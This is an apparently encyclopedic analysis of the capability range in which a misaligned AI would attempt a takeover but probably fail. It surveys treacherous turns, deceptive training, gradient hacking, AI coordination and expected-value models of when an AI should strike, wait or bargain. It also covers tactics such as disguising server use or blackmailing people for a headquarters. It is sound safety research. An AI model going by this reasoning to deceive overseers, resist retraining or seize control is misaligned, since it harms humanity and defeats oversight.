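# The capability range in which a misaligned AI could attempt a takeover but would probably fail

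## What the window is and why its width is disputed

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. AI safety researchers have long worried that such a system, once capable enough, could carry out a takeover, in which AI systems gain irreversible control over humanity's future. Before AI reaches that point, there may be a range of capability in which a misaligned AI already has reason to try for control but would probably fail, because its operators would catch it, its plan would contain a mistake, or other people and AIs would be strong enough to stop it. If AI systems spend a long time in this range, people may see attempts fail and have a chance to respond, but if AI systems skip it, the first attempt anyone sees may succeed.

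The window's lower edge is the capability at which a misaligned AI first finds a takeover attempt worthwhile. Its upper edge is the capability at which an attempt would almost always succeed, for which 95% is a convenient threshold. Capability here means ability at anything that helps in winning control, such as planning, hacking or persuasion. Both edges also depend on the AI's circumstances. The lower edge is higher if the AI expects to get most of what it wants by cooperating, because it then has less reason to try. Well-defended computers and laboratories raise the upper edge, since the AI needs more ability to win.

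An attempt is an action that an AI chooses partly because it expects the action to lead to takeover. This definition is awkward to apply because outsiders can only infer an AI's reasons. But the alternative is to count every serious AI accident as a failed takeover, which would make the window seem to contain many attempts even if no AI had made one.

### Harm, attempts and success

Arguments about AI danger often conflate causing harm, attempting takeover and succeeding at takeover. An AI can kill people without attempting takeover. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a driverless truck that crashes into oncoming traffic and a military drone that fires on civilians, both through errors of judgment. An AI can also attempt takeover without succeeding or hurting anyone, for example if it starts copying itself to outside computers as a first step toward control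 and its operators stop it within the minute.

AIs could take over without any of them attempting to. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) describes a "gradual takeover" in which companies and governments find it advantageous to hand one function after another to AI systems, until the AIs make all the decisions. The window, as defined here, doesn't apply to this scenario because there is no attempt that could fail.

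The ability to cause great damage is also distinct from the ability to take lasting control. Sotala notes that a person with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence. An AI with one "crucial capability", such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation, could do enormous damage even if it were mediocre at everything else. Lasting control requires more, because the AI has to survive the response and then keep what it has won. An AI that turns on its developers may also want less than control of the world. Sotala suggests that it might only seek more autonomy, or a position from which it could defeat a takeover by a stronger AI. Whether that counts as a takeover attempt depends on whether the AI expects it to lead to control.

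### The treacherous turn and the sordid stumble

Bostrom gave the best-known reason to think that a misaligned AI would not show itself early. In his story, years of ordinary automation bring accidents, which engineers trace to the machines' poor judgment. Smarter machines have fewer accidents, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research group then builds a generally intelligent system, tests it in a closed environment, finds that it behaves better as it gets smarter, and lets it out. But the conclusion holds only up to some level of ability, beyond which it is fatally wrong. In this pattern, which Bostrom called the treacherous turn, the AI cooperates while it is weak, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough and begins to remake the world according to its own values.

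The obvious mechanism is deliberate patience, in which the AI behaves well so that it can build up strength. Bostrom warns against reading the idea only in that way, and two of his variations bear on the window. In one, the AI's goal is to please the project's sponsor, and for a long time it can do so only by working well. It then becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve this more reliably. A test before that point would find no hidden plan, because the AI had none. In the other variation, the AI does not mind being shut down, because it expects its developers to build a successor with similar goals. It might malfunction on purpose in a way that reassures the engineers who examine it, so that they trust the next system more. If it does this to help its successor win control, it has made an attempt in the sense defined above, even though observers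 would record a harmless bug.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who works mainly on the open-source project OpenCog, disagreed. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, his 2015 review of Bostrom's book, he granted that nobody could rule out a treacherous turn but saw no reason to expect one to be especially likely. He also thought that researchers could study the matter by experiment, with AIs well below human level. In an essay on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he considered a system that rises from below human level to human level, is taught human values consistently in real dealings with people, and has little computing power beyond what its tasks require. He argued that it would very probably come to act on those values sincerely, because having them is simpler to learn than faking them. He allowed that the argument might hold for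 some AI designs more than for others.

Goertzel argued that a well-taught AI would mostly turn out fine. Other writers borrowed only his premise that faking good values is hard, and applied it to AIs that do end up with bad values. Their claim became known as the "sordid stumble". As Stuart Armstrong and a co-author state it, an AI without the values people want will reveal this before it becomes able to deceive them about it, because its first lies will be unskilled and its overseers will see through them.

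Armstrong and his co-author reject the idea of the stumble because, they argue, an AI can be deceptive without ever having been a beginner at it. They imagine a company training a system to choose news stories that readers will label "unbiased". The readers are biased themselves, so the system learns from the start to produce the appearance of fairness. By trial and error, it finds that adding one blatantly slanted story to twenty others makes some readers mark those twenty as fair. It then extends the trick to more kinds of reader. It never decides to start lying, so there is no clumsy first lie to catch. One reader answered that developers could still force a choice by placing the system in a test world with simulated people, where it would have to either manipulate them and be found out or hold back. That seems right, though a system that held back would be doing what Bostrom feared.

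The *Treacherous Turn* entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk has taken place, ties the choice between the two pictures to questions about training, such as how common deception is and how much easier it is to train robust abilities than robust good aims. If many tasks reward general competence and very few reward having exactly human goals, ability will tend to develop faster than good values, and stumbles will be less likely. The dispute was prominent enough that *Modeling and interpreting expert disagreement about artificial superintelligence*, by Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, used it as the example for a formal model of how experts differ about catastrophic risk.

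A sordid stumble is different from a failed takeover. An AI that tells a transparent lie has exposed its aims, but it may have done so at a level of ability where a bid for control would be absurd. Goertzel and Bostrom were arguing about whether an AI would reveal bad aims before it learned to hide them. The window concerns a later stage, when an AI that has hidden its aims decides whether to act on them.

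### Kokotajlo's narrow range

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, raised that later question on LessWrong in 2020. He asked which events could plausibly serve as a warning shot, a visible failure that leads many people to take the danger of AI takeover more seriously. To count, an event had to change the minds of more than half of the relevant people, such as AI researchers and government officials, who had been skeptical or dismissive. His example was a misaligned AI about as smart as a very smart human politician, which escapes, tries to conquer the world, and gets as far as North Korea before somebody stops it.

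He did not find such stories very plausible. He wrote that the range of AI capability between "too stupid to do significant damage" of a frightening kind and "too smart to fail" at takeover is very narrow, and that systems inside that range would probably realize that they were in it and bide their time.

These reasons are independent. One is that little ability separates an AI that can scare people from one that can beat them, which would make Kokotajlo's range narrow. The other is that an AI would choose to wait. If that is true, the width of his range hardly matters, because a patient AI could pass through a very broad range of ability without trying anything. His range also starts at a different point from the window. It starts where an AI can do frightening damage, whereas the window starts where an AI would choose to attempt a takeover. Patience therefore narrows the window by raising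 its lower edge toward the upper one, but it doesn't change the width of his range. A reckless AI might even make a hopeless attempt before it could frighten anybody, in which case the window would start below his range.

Kokotajlo allowed for an exception. An AI inside the narrow range might have little to gain from waiting, given its values and situation, and so might gamble on escape and conquest even though it knew its chance of success was only 1%. It would get part of the way and fail. He thought there was roughly a 5% chance of something like this happening, an offhand estimate made in a forum thread without any calculation. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who replied to him there, expected plenty of lesser failures that look like malice. Still, anyone who expects many attempts in this range has to explain, as Kokotajlo did for his exception, why an AI would act while its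 odds are bad.

### Strategic advantage and the first critical try

Bostrom's "strong enough" and Kokotajlo's "too smart to fail" both refer to what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. An AI, or a set of AIs, has one when it would succeed at takeover if it tried. It might never use the advantage, so an AI with good aims could hold one indefinitely without causing harm.

Sotala thought this bar left out too much, so he introduced the weaker term "major strategic advantage". It means enough technological or other superiority to threaten human society with catastrophe, which he defines as serious damage on a global scale with ten million or more deaths. An AI can reach that level with no prospect of taking control. Its takeover attempt might kill a large part of humanity and still fail, with the AI destroyed in the process. Sotala's chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI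 Risk* adds that the abilities needed for a major strategic advantage could emerge at any point between today's narrower systems and full superintelligence.

The most dangerous AI in the window is one with a major but not a decisive advantage. In Sotala's scenario of "the wars of the desperate AIs", many groups build AIs that are misaligned and only moderately capable. Each AI reasons that some other prototype may be stronger, so its own chances, already poor, will get worse if it waits. One after another they break away, and some do catastrophic damage before people contain them. Sotala also worries that a world in turmoil would coordinate badly and might handle the next runaway system worse. Failed attempts could therefore do more harm than the term "warning shot" suggests.

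People often express a related worry, that humanity has to get AI alignment (the work of giving AI systems the aims their developers intend) right on the "first critical try" and cannot learn from failure. Carlsmith, in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, ties the phrase to the first moment when AIs have a decisive strategic advantage, of which he distinguishes four kinds. From then on, people depend on the AIs' motives because they can no longer rely on the AIs being unable to win. Humans are the ones making the "try", so it takes place even if the AIs do nothing, and people may not know that it is under way.

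Carlsmith argues that the phrase "critical try" can sound more alarming than it should. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since the water could be poisoned, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes get hard technical things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practicing on similar enough problems with lower stakes. And they can learn from less severe AI failures, including by catching AIs attempting a takeover. He thinks people should worry that lower-stakes cases may not teach them enough about the high-stakes one.

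The first critical try falls at about the upper edge of the window, so any takeover attempt that people could survive and study has to happen below that edge. If the window is empty, people would have no failed takeover attempts to learn from. They could still learn from laboratory experiments and from the failures of systems that were not attempting takeover, but how well those substitute for a real attempt is a separate dispute.

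### Width and duration

"Narrow" can describe an amount of capability or a length of time. The window's width is the distance between its edges on some scale of ability, and its duration is the calendar time that the most capable AI systems spend between those edges. A window three model generations wide lasts eighteen months if a new generation arrives every six months, and three months if one arrives every month. If developers stopped making progress halfway through, even a very thin window could last for decades. A single large jump from one system to the next could skip the window entirely.

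The window's width is also hard to measure because capability has no natural unit. Goertzel's review approvingly repeats Bostrom's comparison, in which the gap between a superhuman AI and a person is like the gap between a person and a mouse, while Einstein and the village idiot are almost side by side. On that scale, a window covering the entire human range would look narrow, yet AI developers might need years to cross it. Kokotajlo's "very narrow" referred to capability, so estimating how much warning to expect also requires knowing the speed of progress.

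Some argue that the window is nearly empty, because an AI capable enough to have a real chance of takeover would also see that waiting improves its chances, and so would wait until it was almost certain to succeed. Others argue that the window is wide. They think some AIs would have reason to try much earlier, because rivals or replacement could end their chances altogether, and that defenses against takeover would keep the odds of success low across a large range of capability.

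## When a misaligned AI would find an attempt worthwhile

A misaligned AI that could attempt a takeover could instead keep working for its developers, hide its aims and try later, or ask for a deal. If any of these is worth more to it than attempting a takeover now, it has no reason to make the attempt, however capable it is. The lower end of the capability range therefore depends on what the AI wants and what it expects to happen to it, as well as on what it can do.

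### The break-even probability

Suppose the AI values a successful takeover at S, a failed attempt at F and its best alternative at W, where all three numbers measure how far an outcome serves the AI's own aims. An attempt that succeeds with probability q has an expected value of qS + (1 − q)F. This is more than W when

q > (W − F) / (S − F)

The fraction on the right is the break-even probability. It is the gap between the alternative and failure, divided by the gap between success and failure.

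If S is 100 and F is 0, the break-even probability is 20% when the alternative is worth 20 and 95% when it is worth 95. A worse failure also raises the break-even probability. If failure is worth −100, perhaps because the developers would retrain the AI to work against its old aims, and the alternative is worth 20, the AI needs a 60% chance of success. For an AI that expects to be deleted tomorrow unless it takes over, W equals F, so any chance of success is enough. Kokotajlo's AI that gambles on a 1% chance would have to be nearly in this position.

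The range starts at the capability where the AI's chance of success first reaches its break-even probability, and ends where that chance reaches 95%. An AI that breaks even at 20% might make an attempt anywhere between those two points. For an AI that breaks even at 95%, the range is empty, even if it has the same abilities and faces the same defenses. How much more capability an AI needs to raise its chance from 20% to 95% depends on what success requires. An AI that misjudges its odds may act too early or too late.

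W covers the AI's whole future if it does not act now, including the chance of a better attempt later. If a patient AI expects to grow much stronger while keeping its aims and its freedom to act, it can expect to get most of S by waiting. Its W is then close to S, so its break-even probability is close to 100%, and there is almost no capability range in which it would attempt a takeover but probably fail.

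### Carlsmith's framework

The formula assumes an AI that has aims, makes plans and compares them. Carlsmith sets out the conditions an AI must meet to fit this description. He writes about AIs "going rogue", meaning any problematic and unintended pursuit of power, but his conditions also apply to takeover attempts.

Some of the conditions concern agency. The AI's plans have to drive its behavior, and being able to write good plans doesn't guarantee that they will. It has to stick to a plan long enough to carry it out. It also has to know enough about the world to notice routes to power, and it has to consider using them. Other conditions concern motivation. The AI must care at least a little about some outcome in the world, and its concern must reach far enough into the future for it to gain power and then use it. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task.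 Extra computing power might help, but the AI may not have time to get it by hacking.

Carlsmith thinks that existing AI agents already satisfy many of these conditions and that developers will keep building such agents because customers want AIs that can run long projects. He is less sure about the time horizon. An AI that grows a company over five years needs some patience, but he sees no strong commercial reason to build AIs that care about an unlimited future.

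That leaves the AI's incentives, which he thinks people often analyze too little. He compares the AI's best rogue option with its best non-rogue option and distinguishes four attitudes. "Ambition" is how much the AI values the power it would get, "failure-aversion" is how much it dislikes failing, and "satisfaction" is how good the non-rogue option is for it. These correspond roughly to S, F and W. The fourth, "inhibition", is the AI's reluctance to take the steps the plan requires. In one of his examples, an employee might want the money she could get by hacking her company's payment system and expect to get away with it, but still refuse because she thinks stealing is wrong.

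The formula can include an inhibition as a penalty, I, that the AI bears whether the attempt succeeds or fails. The break-even probability becomes (W − F + I) / (S − F). With S at 100, F at 0 and W at 20, an inhibition of 30 raises the break-even probability from 20% to 50%, and an inhibition above 80 makes the attempt not worthwhile even if success is certain. But an inhibition may apply to only one method. An AI that hates lying but has no objection to hacking will look for a plan without lies, so the inhibition protects people only to the extent that the remaining plans are worse for the AI.

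Carlsmith suggests that classic arguments for AI danger give little attention to these trade-offs because they tend to assume a superintelligent AI that could take over very easily and by a great many routes. Such an AI needn't worry about failure and can probably find a route that its inhibitions allow, so it only has to prefer having control to its best alternative. In the formula, when q is almost 1, an attempt is worthwhile if S is even slightly greater than W.

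Instrumental convergence, the claim that power is useful for almost any aim, is enough to predict an attempt by an AI with an easy route to takeover, but not by an AI in the window, whose odds are much worse. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent AI would have the easy route, especially if progress is fast, but he doesn't think the classic argument should replace an analysis of weaker systems. I think he is right, and his point applies to optimists as well as pessimists. Instrumental convergence alone doesn't imply that AIs will make early, failing attempts, so anyone who counts on such attempts as warnings needs another reason to expect them.

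### The confrontation model, with and without failure

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models the AI's choice between cooperating with humans and confronting them. The AI collects a reward of 1 in every time step for as long as it runs, and a reward one step later is worth only γ times as much to it, where γ is below 1. In each step humans shut the AI down with probability p, after which it gets nothing. If it cooperates forever, its expected reward is 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p)). If it confronts the humans, it takes a one-time penalty C and collects its reward from the next step on with no risk of shutdown, for a total of −C + γ / (1 − γ).

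With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per step, cooperation is worth 50.25 steps' reward and confrontation is worth 99 − C, where C is the loss from the conflict. The AI does better by confronting if C is below 48.75. A less patient AI, with γ at 0.9 and a 10% risk, should confront only if C is below about 3.7. With γ at 0.5, the AI does better by cooperating even if the risk is 50% and C is zero, because it cares too little about the future that confrontation would secure.

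This model contains no window because Saklakov assumes, for simplicity, that confrontation always succeeds, which puts his AI above the upper edge from the start. He also concludes that the AI should either confront at once or never. That conclusion depends on the same assumption, and he acknowledges in a footnote that the analysis would be more complex if waiting improved the AI's chances or reduced its losses.

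This extension, which is not in Saklakov's paper, adds a chance of failure. Suppose an AI that fails still loses C and gets nothing afterwards. If γ is 0.99 and C is 5, success is worth 94 and failure −5. At a shutdown risk of 1% per step, the alternative is worth 50.25, so the break-even probability of success is 55.25 / 99, or about 56%. At a risk of 10%, the alternative is worth only 9.17, and the break-even probability for an AI with the same abilities falls to about 14%.

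Those figures compare an attempt now with cooperation forever. Suppose instead the AI could wait ten steps, collecting its reward and risking shutdown in the meantime, and then make an attempt with a 95% chance of success. Waiting becomes the best alternative to an immediate attempt, so both break-even probabilities rise.

| Shutdown risk per step | Break-even if the AI would otherwise cooperate forever | Break-even if it could wait ten steps for 95% odds |
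|---|---|---|
| 1% | 56% | 88% |
| 10% | 14% | 40% |

The model also limits the AI's gain from winning to safety from shutdown, because the AI's reward per step is the same before and after confrontation. With no shutdown risk, it would never confront anyone. A misaligned AI might expect much more from control. If success multiplied its reward by ten, the break-even probabilities in the middle column would drop to about 6% and 1%, but those in the last column would drop only to about 79% and 31%. A larger prize makes a risky attempt more attractive relative to lasting cooperation, but it also makes a later and safer attempt more valuable, so a very ambitious AI's choice would depend mainly on whether it can wait.

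Saklakov draws a stronger conclusion, that a misaligned AI will almost always have an incentive to confront humans. He relies on a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that optimal agents avoid shutdown for most reward functions in a broad class of environments. But an agent that prefers to avoid shutdown may still accept some risk of it when the alternative is worse. In several cases in his table, the AI does better by accepting that risk.

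He then considers how the humans would respond. He argues that if the AI loses nothing by fighting and both sides know it, there is no stable peace, because the humans would do better to shut it down first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe the same problem, in which each side may have reason to strike first even though both would prefer to cooperate. Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, criticizes earlier writers for neglecting the possibility that an AI might attack people because it sees them as a threat to its existence.

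Adding the chance of failure changes this argument. An AI with a 30% chance of success and no way to improve it would not act at a shutdown risk of 1% per step, so people could leave it running without provoking an attempt. If they became nervous and the risk rose to 10%, the same AI would act. A shutdown that works still ends the danger from that system, but one that the AI can see coming and has time to prevent can provoke an attempt.

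### Can the AI afford to wait?

Suppose an AI cares mainly about what it would gain from a takeover, and losing its chance to attempt one would be as bad for it as failing. Let q₁ be its chance of success now, q₂ its chance of success later, and s the chance that it will still be able to act later, with the same aims. It should wait if s × q₂ is greater than q₁.

An AI can have good reason to wait if its odds of success are growing. If it has a 20% chance now and would have an 80% chance next year, it should wait unless the risk of losing the opportunity is above 75%. But an AI whose odds would rise only from 85% to 95% should act now if that risk is above about 11%. Waiting is easiest to justify while the odds are poor and rising fast, which is also when an attempt would be most likely to fail. As the odds approach certainty, the AI gains less by waiting, so even a patient AI may act slightly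 below the upper edge, which would leave it a narrow window.

The prospect of retraining is one reason a misaligned AI might attempt a takeover early. Developers may change its aims, deliberately or by accident, and judged by its present aims this could be as bad as deletion. An AI that understands its training might try to protect itself by giving whatever answers earn a high score. Its score would then no longer depend on its aims, so training would put no particular pressure on the AI to change or keep them, and they could drift as a side effect of other changes. The AI might try to steer its own training, a tactic that researchers call gradient hacking. If it learns to do this before it has a serious chance of takeover, retraining gives it little reason to hurry.

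An AI might accept a small change in its successor's aims in return for a large gain in ability, since it loses little if the successor wants nearly the same things. The risk to the AI is that small changes add up. Once its aims have partly changed, it may no longer want to prevent further changes.

If developers train each generation of AI separately, an AI that waits does not grow stronger but is replaced by a stronger successor. Growing ability is then a reason to wait only if the AI expects the successor to share its aims or to honor some arrangement with it. Bostrom describes an AI with this expectation, which accepts shutdown because its developers will build another with similar goals. An AI that expects each new model to have unrelated aims may have only months to act before it is retired, and its odds may never be better than they are now. What an AI expects of its successors seems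 to be the most important factor in whether it would wait, because it determines whether technical progress is a reason to wait or to hurry.

Waiting also exposes an AI to discovery. It has to appear aligned on every task while its developers get better at inspecting it, and one slip could end its chances. Its project might also lose funding, or its developer might close, and the AI can do little to prevent either. Rival AIs are another reason to act early, as in Sotala's "wars of the desperate AIs", because a rival that wins control may disregard the loser's aims. Saklakov suggests that one of two misaligned AIs might confront humans first to get ahead of the other.

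However, an AI that waits and behaves well may be trusted with more access, computing power and important work, which would help a later attempt. It may also get some of what it wants lawfully, which gives waiting some value of its own. But defenses can improve in the meantime, which makes these gains less certain. If defenses improve faster than the AI does, its chance of success will be lower later (q₂) than now (q₁), and an AI that foresees this should act at once or give up the idea.

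### Compromise instead of conflict

A misaligned AI has options besides attempting a takeover now or later. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the economics of AI, argues that people shouldn't treat takeover as the obvious strategy for such an AI. In his view, an agent weaker than the rest of the world combined would be taking a gamble that would probably fail, and it will usually have better ways to pursue its aims, such as trade and bargaining. He thinks this holds especially for AIs at or slightly above human level. Such an AI could openly admit that its values differ from people's, so it would have less need to deceive them.

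He points to human society, where almost no two people have exactly the same values, yet most people do not live under constant threat of violent overthrow by everyone else. If different values were enough to give powerful agents a reason for violent takeover, he argues, history would contain far more attempts than it does. In the formula, W is high in a world with trade and enforceable agreements, so an attempt makes sense only if it is very likely to succeed.

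An obvious weakness of the comparison with human society is that no single person can copy himself or become stronger than everyone else combined, and when one human group has been far stronger than another, it has often conquered the weaker one. One reader of a forum post introducing *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* doubted that the much weaker side could negotiate at all, and thought that working out how to bargain with humans would be a small part of ants' survival problem. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* responds to such analogies by offering others, including mutualism, in which two groups or species each provide something the other values. Barnett's argument is strongest for AIs with poor odds and weakest for those near the upper edge of the range. It is still important here because the AIs with poor odds are the ones whose attempts would fail.

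*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, gives the fullest answer to the compromise argument. The paper grew partly out of an online exchange between Barnett and Wei Dai. Goldstein focuses on a broad middle range of capability, because much weaker AIs would pose little risk to humanity and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain. This range is close to the window, though he defines it by the balance of power and not by what the AI would choose.

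He starts from a standard model of war that supports Barnett's position. Two sides divide a pot of resources worth 1, and war destroys a share d of it. If the AI would win with probability q, it expects q(1 − d) from war, and the humans expect (1 − q)(1 − d). With even odds and a fifth of the resources destroyed, each side expects 0.4, so both would prefer to war any division that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6. Such a division always exists because war destroys some of the resources.

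If an AI already holds a share w of the resources, would get nothing after losing, and expects war to destroy a fraction d of the resources, its break-even probability of winning is w / (1 − d). With a fifth of the resources destroyed, an AI that holds 5% would need about a 6% chance of winning to find an attempt worthwhile, while one that holds 40% would need a 50% chance. A bargain that gives the AI a larger share therefore raises the minimum capability at which it would attempt a takeover. The share needed to deter an attempt grows with the AI's chance of winning, from 8% at a 10% chance to 72% at a 90% chance.

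Goldstein argues that such bargains are especially likely to break down between humans and AIs. One cause is disagreement about who would win. AI capabilities are hard to measure, and a score on a multiple-choice test doesn't obviously translate into a chance of victory. Nobody has fought such a war before, and both sides might bluff. Some people may also regard AIs as permanently docile tools, so they would be certain of winning and offer nothing.

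The other cause that matters most for the window is a shift in power. If the AI is getting stronger, it may be able to demand better terms later, so humans cannot rely on its promise to respect a deal made today. They might then attack while they still have the advantage, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. The AI might foresee this and strike first. Goldstein considers sudden jumps in AI ability more dangerous than gradual shifts, citing work by the political scientist James Fearon in which rational parties can sometimes keep bargaining through a gradual shift. Some deals would themselves shift power, such as one that weakens the AI by giving humans an off switch or one that strengthens it by letting it improve itself.

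This is a good reply to the claim that compromise will be easy, but it does not show that the AI would attack early. An AI that is gaining strength has reason to accept poor terms for now and wait. The humans have reason to hurry because they are losing strength relative to it. Goldstein's mechanism therefore leads to an attempt inside the window only if the AI expects humans to act on their fear. If they are complacent, the AI can keep to the bargain until it is strong enough to ignore it.

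An AI might try to make its promises believable. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that an AI could have reason to rewrite its aims to become better at cooperating, bargaining and promising. If it came to value keeping an agreement for its own sake, growing stronger would not tempt it to break its word. But for the promise to be believable, others would have to be able to observe the AI's aims at least partly, and a misaligned AI that has been hiding them would be hard to believe.

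Goldstein proposes several remedies, including more trade between humans and AIs, supported by property and contract rights for AIs, and a cap on increases in AI capability. The cap would make bargains more stable by slowing the shift in power. But an AI that was cooperating only because it expected to become stronger might lose that prospect, which would lower its W and could make an attempt at its present odds worthwhile.

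Lawful takeover attempts further complicate Barnett's view. He regards a future in which AIs peacefully accumulate almost all wealth as much better than a violent takeover, and not very bad in itself. But if humans could not reverse the result, it would still be a takeover as defined here, and an AI that pursued wealth partly for that purpose would be making an attempt. An AI that makes a bad investment can go back to its ordinary work, so F is nearly as high as W and the break-even probability is close to zero. Misaligned AIs might therefore begin such attempts long before they would risk violence, and few people would recognize the failures as failed takeovers.

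### Limited and risk-averse aims

According to one bibliography's summary, *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman 2010) argues that the likelihood of AI aggression depends mainly on how much the AI expects to get from cooperation compared with successful and failed aggression. If people can't build reliably safe AIs, they might still reduce the danger by building ones whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy. They could also credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what a threatening AI would get by cooperating and what it would get by winning.

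The formula shows why an AI whose demands are easy to meet would be less likely to find a takeover attempt worthwhile. Suppose an AI wants only a fixed amount of computing power. If cooperation gives it 95% of what it wants and failure gives it nothing, its break-even probability is 95%. An AI that wants as many resources as possible would value the same offer at almost nothing compared with control of the world.

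Risk aversion has a similar effect. Suppose an AI would control 100 units of resources if it won, none if it failed, and 10 if it cooperated. If it values each unit equally, it needs a 10% chance of success to make an attempt worthwhile. If it instead values resources by their square root, 10 units are worth 3.2 to it and 100 units are worth 10, so it needs a 32% chance. If cooperating earned it 25 units, the required chances would rise to 25% and 50%. A modest but secure share can therefore deter a risk-averse AI while its chance of success is still fairly low.

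But the share has to be secure. If the AI's alternative to an attempt is a one-in-ten chance of getting the 100 units later, the risk-averse AI discounts that too, and its break-even probability goes back to 10%. A developer that promises an AI resources but might delete it next month is offering a gamble, and risk aversion gives the AI no reason to prefer that gamble to a takeover attempt with the same odds.

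Limited aims also do not prevent attempts by an AI that could win easily. Bostrom imagines an AI with the goal of making a fixed number of paperclips, which keeps using resources to check that it has made them because it can never be completely sure. Controlling the world would increase its satisfaction only slightly, so it would not attempt a takeover at poor odds. It would act only once success was so nearly certain that the risk of failure no longer mattered, which would put it at or above the upper edge of the capability range.

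## What reliable success requires and how human defenses change it

The upper limit of this capability range depends on whether the AI acts alone, how many copies of it are running, and what people and other AIs can do to stop it.

### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage. An AI has a unilateral advantage if it could take over without help from any other AI agent. A set of AIs has a coordination advantage if its members could take over by working together and are in a position to do so. In the other two kinds, each AI seeks power for itself, without needing to work with the others, and humans cannot deal with all of them. Carlsmith calls this a short-term correlation advantage if the AIs would have to act within a fairly short period for humans to lose control, and a long-term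 correlation advantage if they could act over a long period.

In his example, an AI escapes from a laboratory and copies itself across server farms in one country, and then an unrelated AI does the same in another. Humans may have to handle both at once if the second escape comes a few days after the first, but they may already have regained full control if it comes six months later.

The definitions depend on how one counts agents. Carlsmith roughly treats copies of a model as a single agent if they work toward the same outcomes in the world. A million copies that want the same future could therefore have a unilateral advantage. If each copy cared mainly about its own survival, they would count as a million agents and would have to cooperate.

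The upper end of the range depends on the kind of takeover attempt. Suppose several companies run AIs of similar ability. One AI acting alone would have to defeat the humans and the other companies' AIs, so it might need to be far more capable than any of those AIs. If the other AIs joined it, their present ability might be enough. AIs that couldn't communicate might still overwhelm the defenders if they all acted in the same week, but they would probably need more ability than a coordinated group because they couldn't divide up the work and might fight one another. If they acted over a longer period, they would need even more ability, since each would have to withstand months of human efforts to remove it.

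| Kind of advantage | What would have to happen for humans to lose control | Carlsmith's view of the prospects for avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One agent tries to take over | Avoidable if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each AI |
| Coordination | Several agents try together | Harder, because other AIs will probably be part of the defense |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents seek power within a short period, perhaps without any contact | Harder again, because cutting off communication between AIs doesn't prevent it |
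| Long-term correlation | Many agents seek power over a long period, perhaps without any contact | Easier than the short-term kind, because humans have time to notice and correct each case |

Carlsmith thinks people should aim for a world in which no single AI could take over. But the natural way to restrain one very capable AI is to use others. A company may need a superintelligent AI to defend its computers against a superintelligent hacker, and a country may need an AI-run military to defend itself against another. Even if none of these AIs could take over alone, all of them together might. Carlsmith expects that if development continues unabated, some set of AIs will eventually have a coordination advantage.

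Carlsmith doesn't think this follows automatically. AI tools that aren't agents could do some of the defending, as could ordinary technology that humans can verify, and some kinds of attack may be much harder than defense. The AIs might also be unable to talk to each other without humans noticing. He thinks preventing coordination could be an important line of defense against AIs that are only somewhat superhuman, but that it would be difficult against much more capable ones.

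One reader objected that this kind of reasoning assumes too much about what AI agents will be like. The reader wrote that someone in the 1950s might have been alarmed that everyone would rely on a phone assistant for directions, yet nobody worries that Siri will coordinate to send people the wrong way. The reader conceded that Siri can't coordinate in threatening ways, but expected that by the time AIs can, people may understand them well enough not to worry. That is a reason for optimism about the AIs' motives, but it doesn't affect what they could do if they tried.

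The same AI can therefore be inside the window if it acts alone and above it if other AIs join in. A lone AI's failure would show little about how well several would do together.

### Whether large numbers of human-level AIs could win

Many accounts of takeover give the AI abilities far beyond any human's, such as designing cheap, overwhelming new weapons. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, that AIs could win without such abilities. He imagines AIs that can do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do, and supposes for the sake of argument that they coordinate to overthrow humanity.

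His argument relies on the fact that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates from a report by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That would be more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had, so they could quickly number in the billions.

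People own the servers and can turn them off, which Karnofsky agrees would make takeover harder. If everyone could see what the AIs were trying to do, humans could attack the few places where most of the servers are. The AIs would therefore need what he calls a headquarters, a site where they could run servers and factories safely. They might persuade or blackmail people into renting one, or make a company's servers appear to be doing profitable work while using them for something else. Once a headquarters was established, attacking it could become dangerous enough that governments would hesitate, as they do with many small countries today.

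The AIs would also lack bodies, but Karnofsky thinks that human allies, robots and military equipment could make up for that. He also doesn't think that spreading AI among many companies and governments would keep people safe. If the AIs are willing to side with each other against humans, the outcome depends on their combined strength relative to humans. He considers a world with few AIs more dangerous in many ways, because one AI could then copy itself with little competition for server space.

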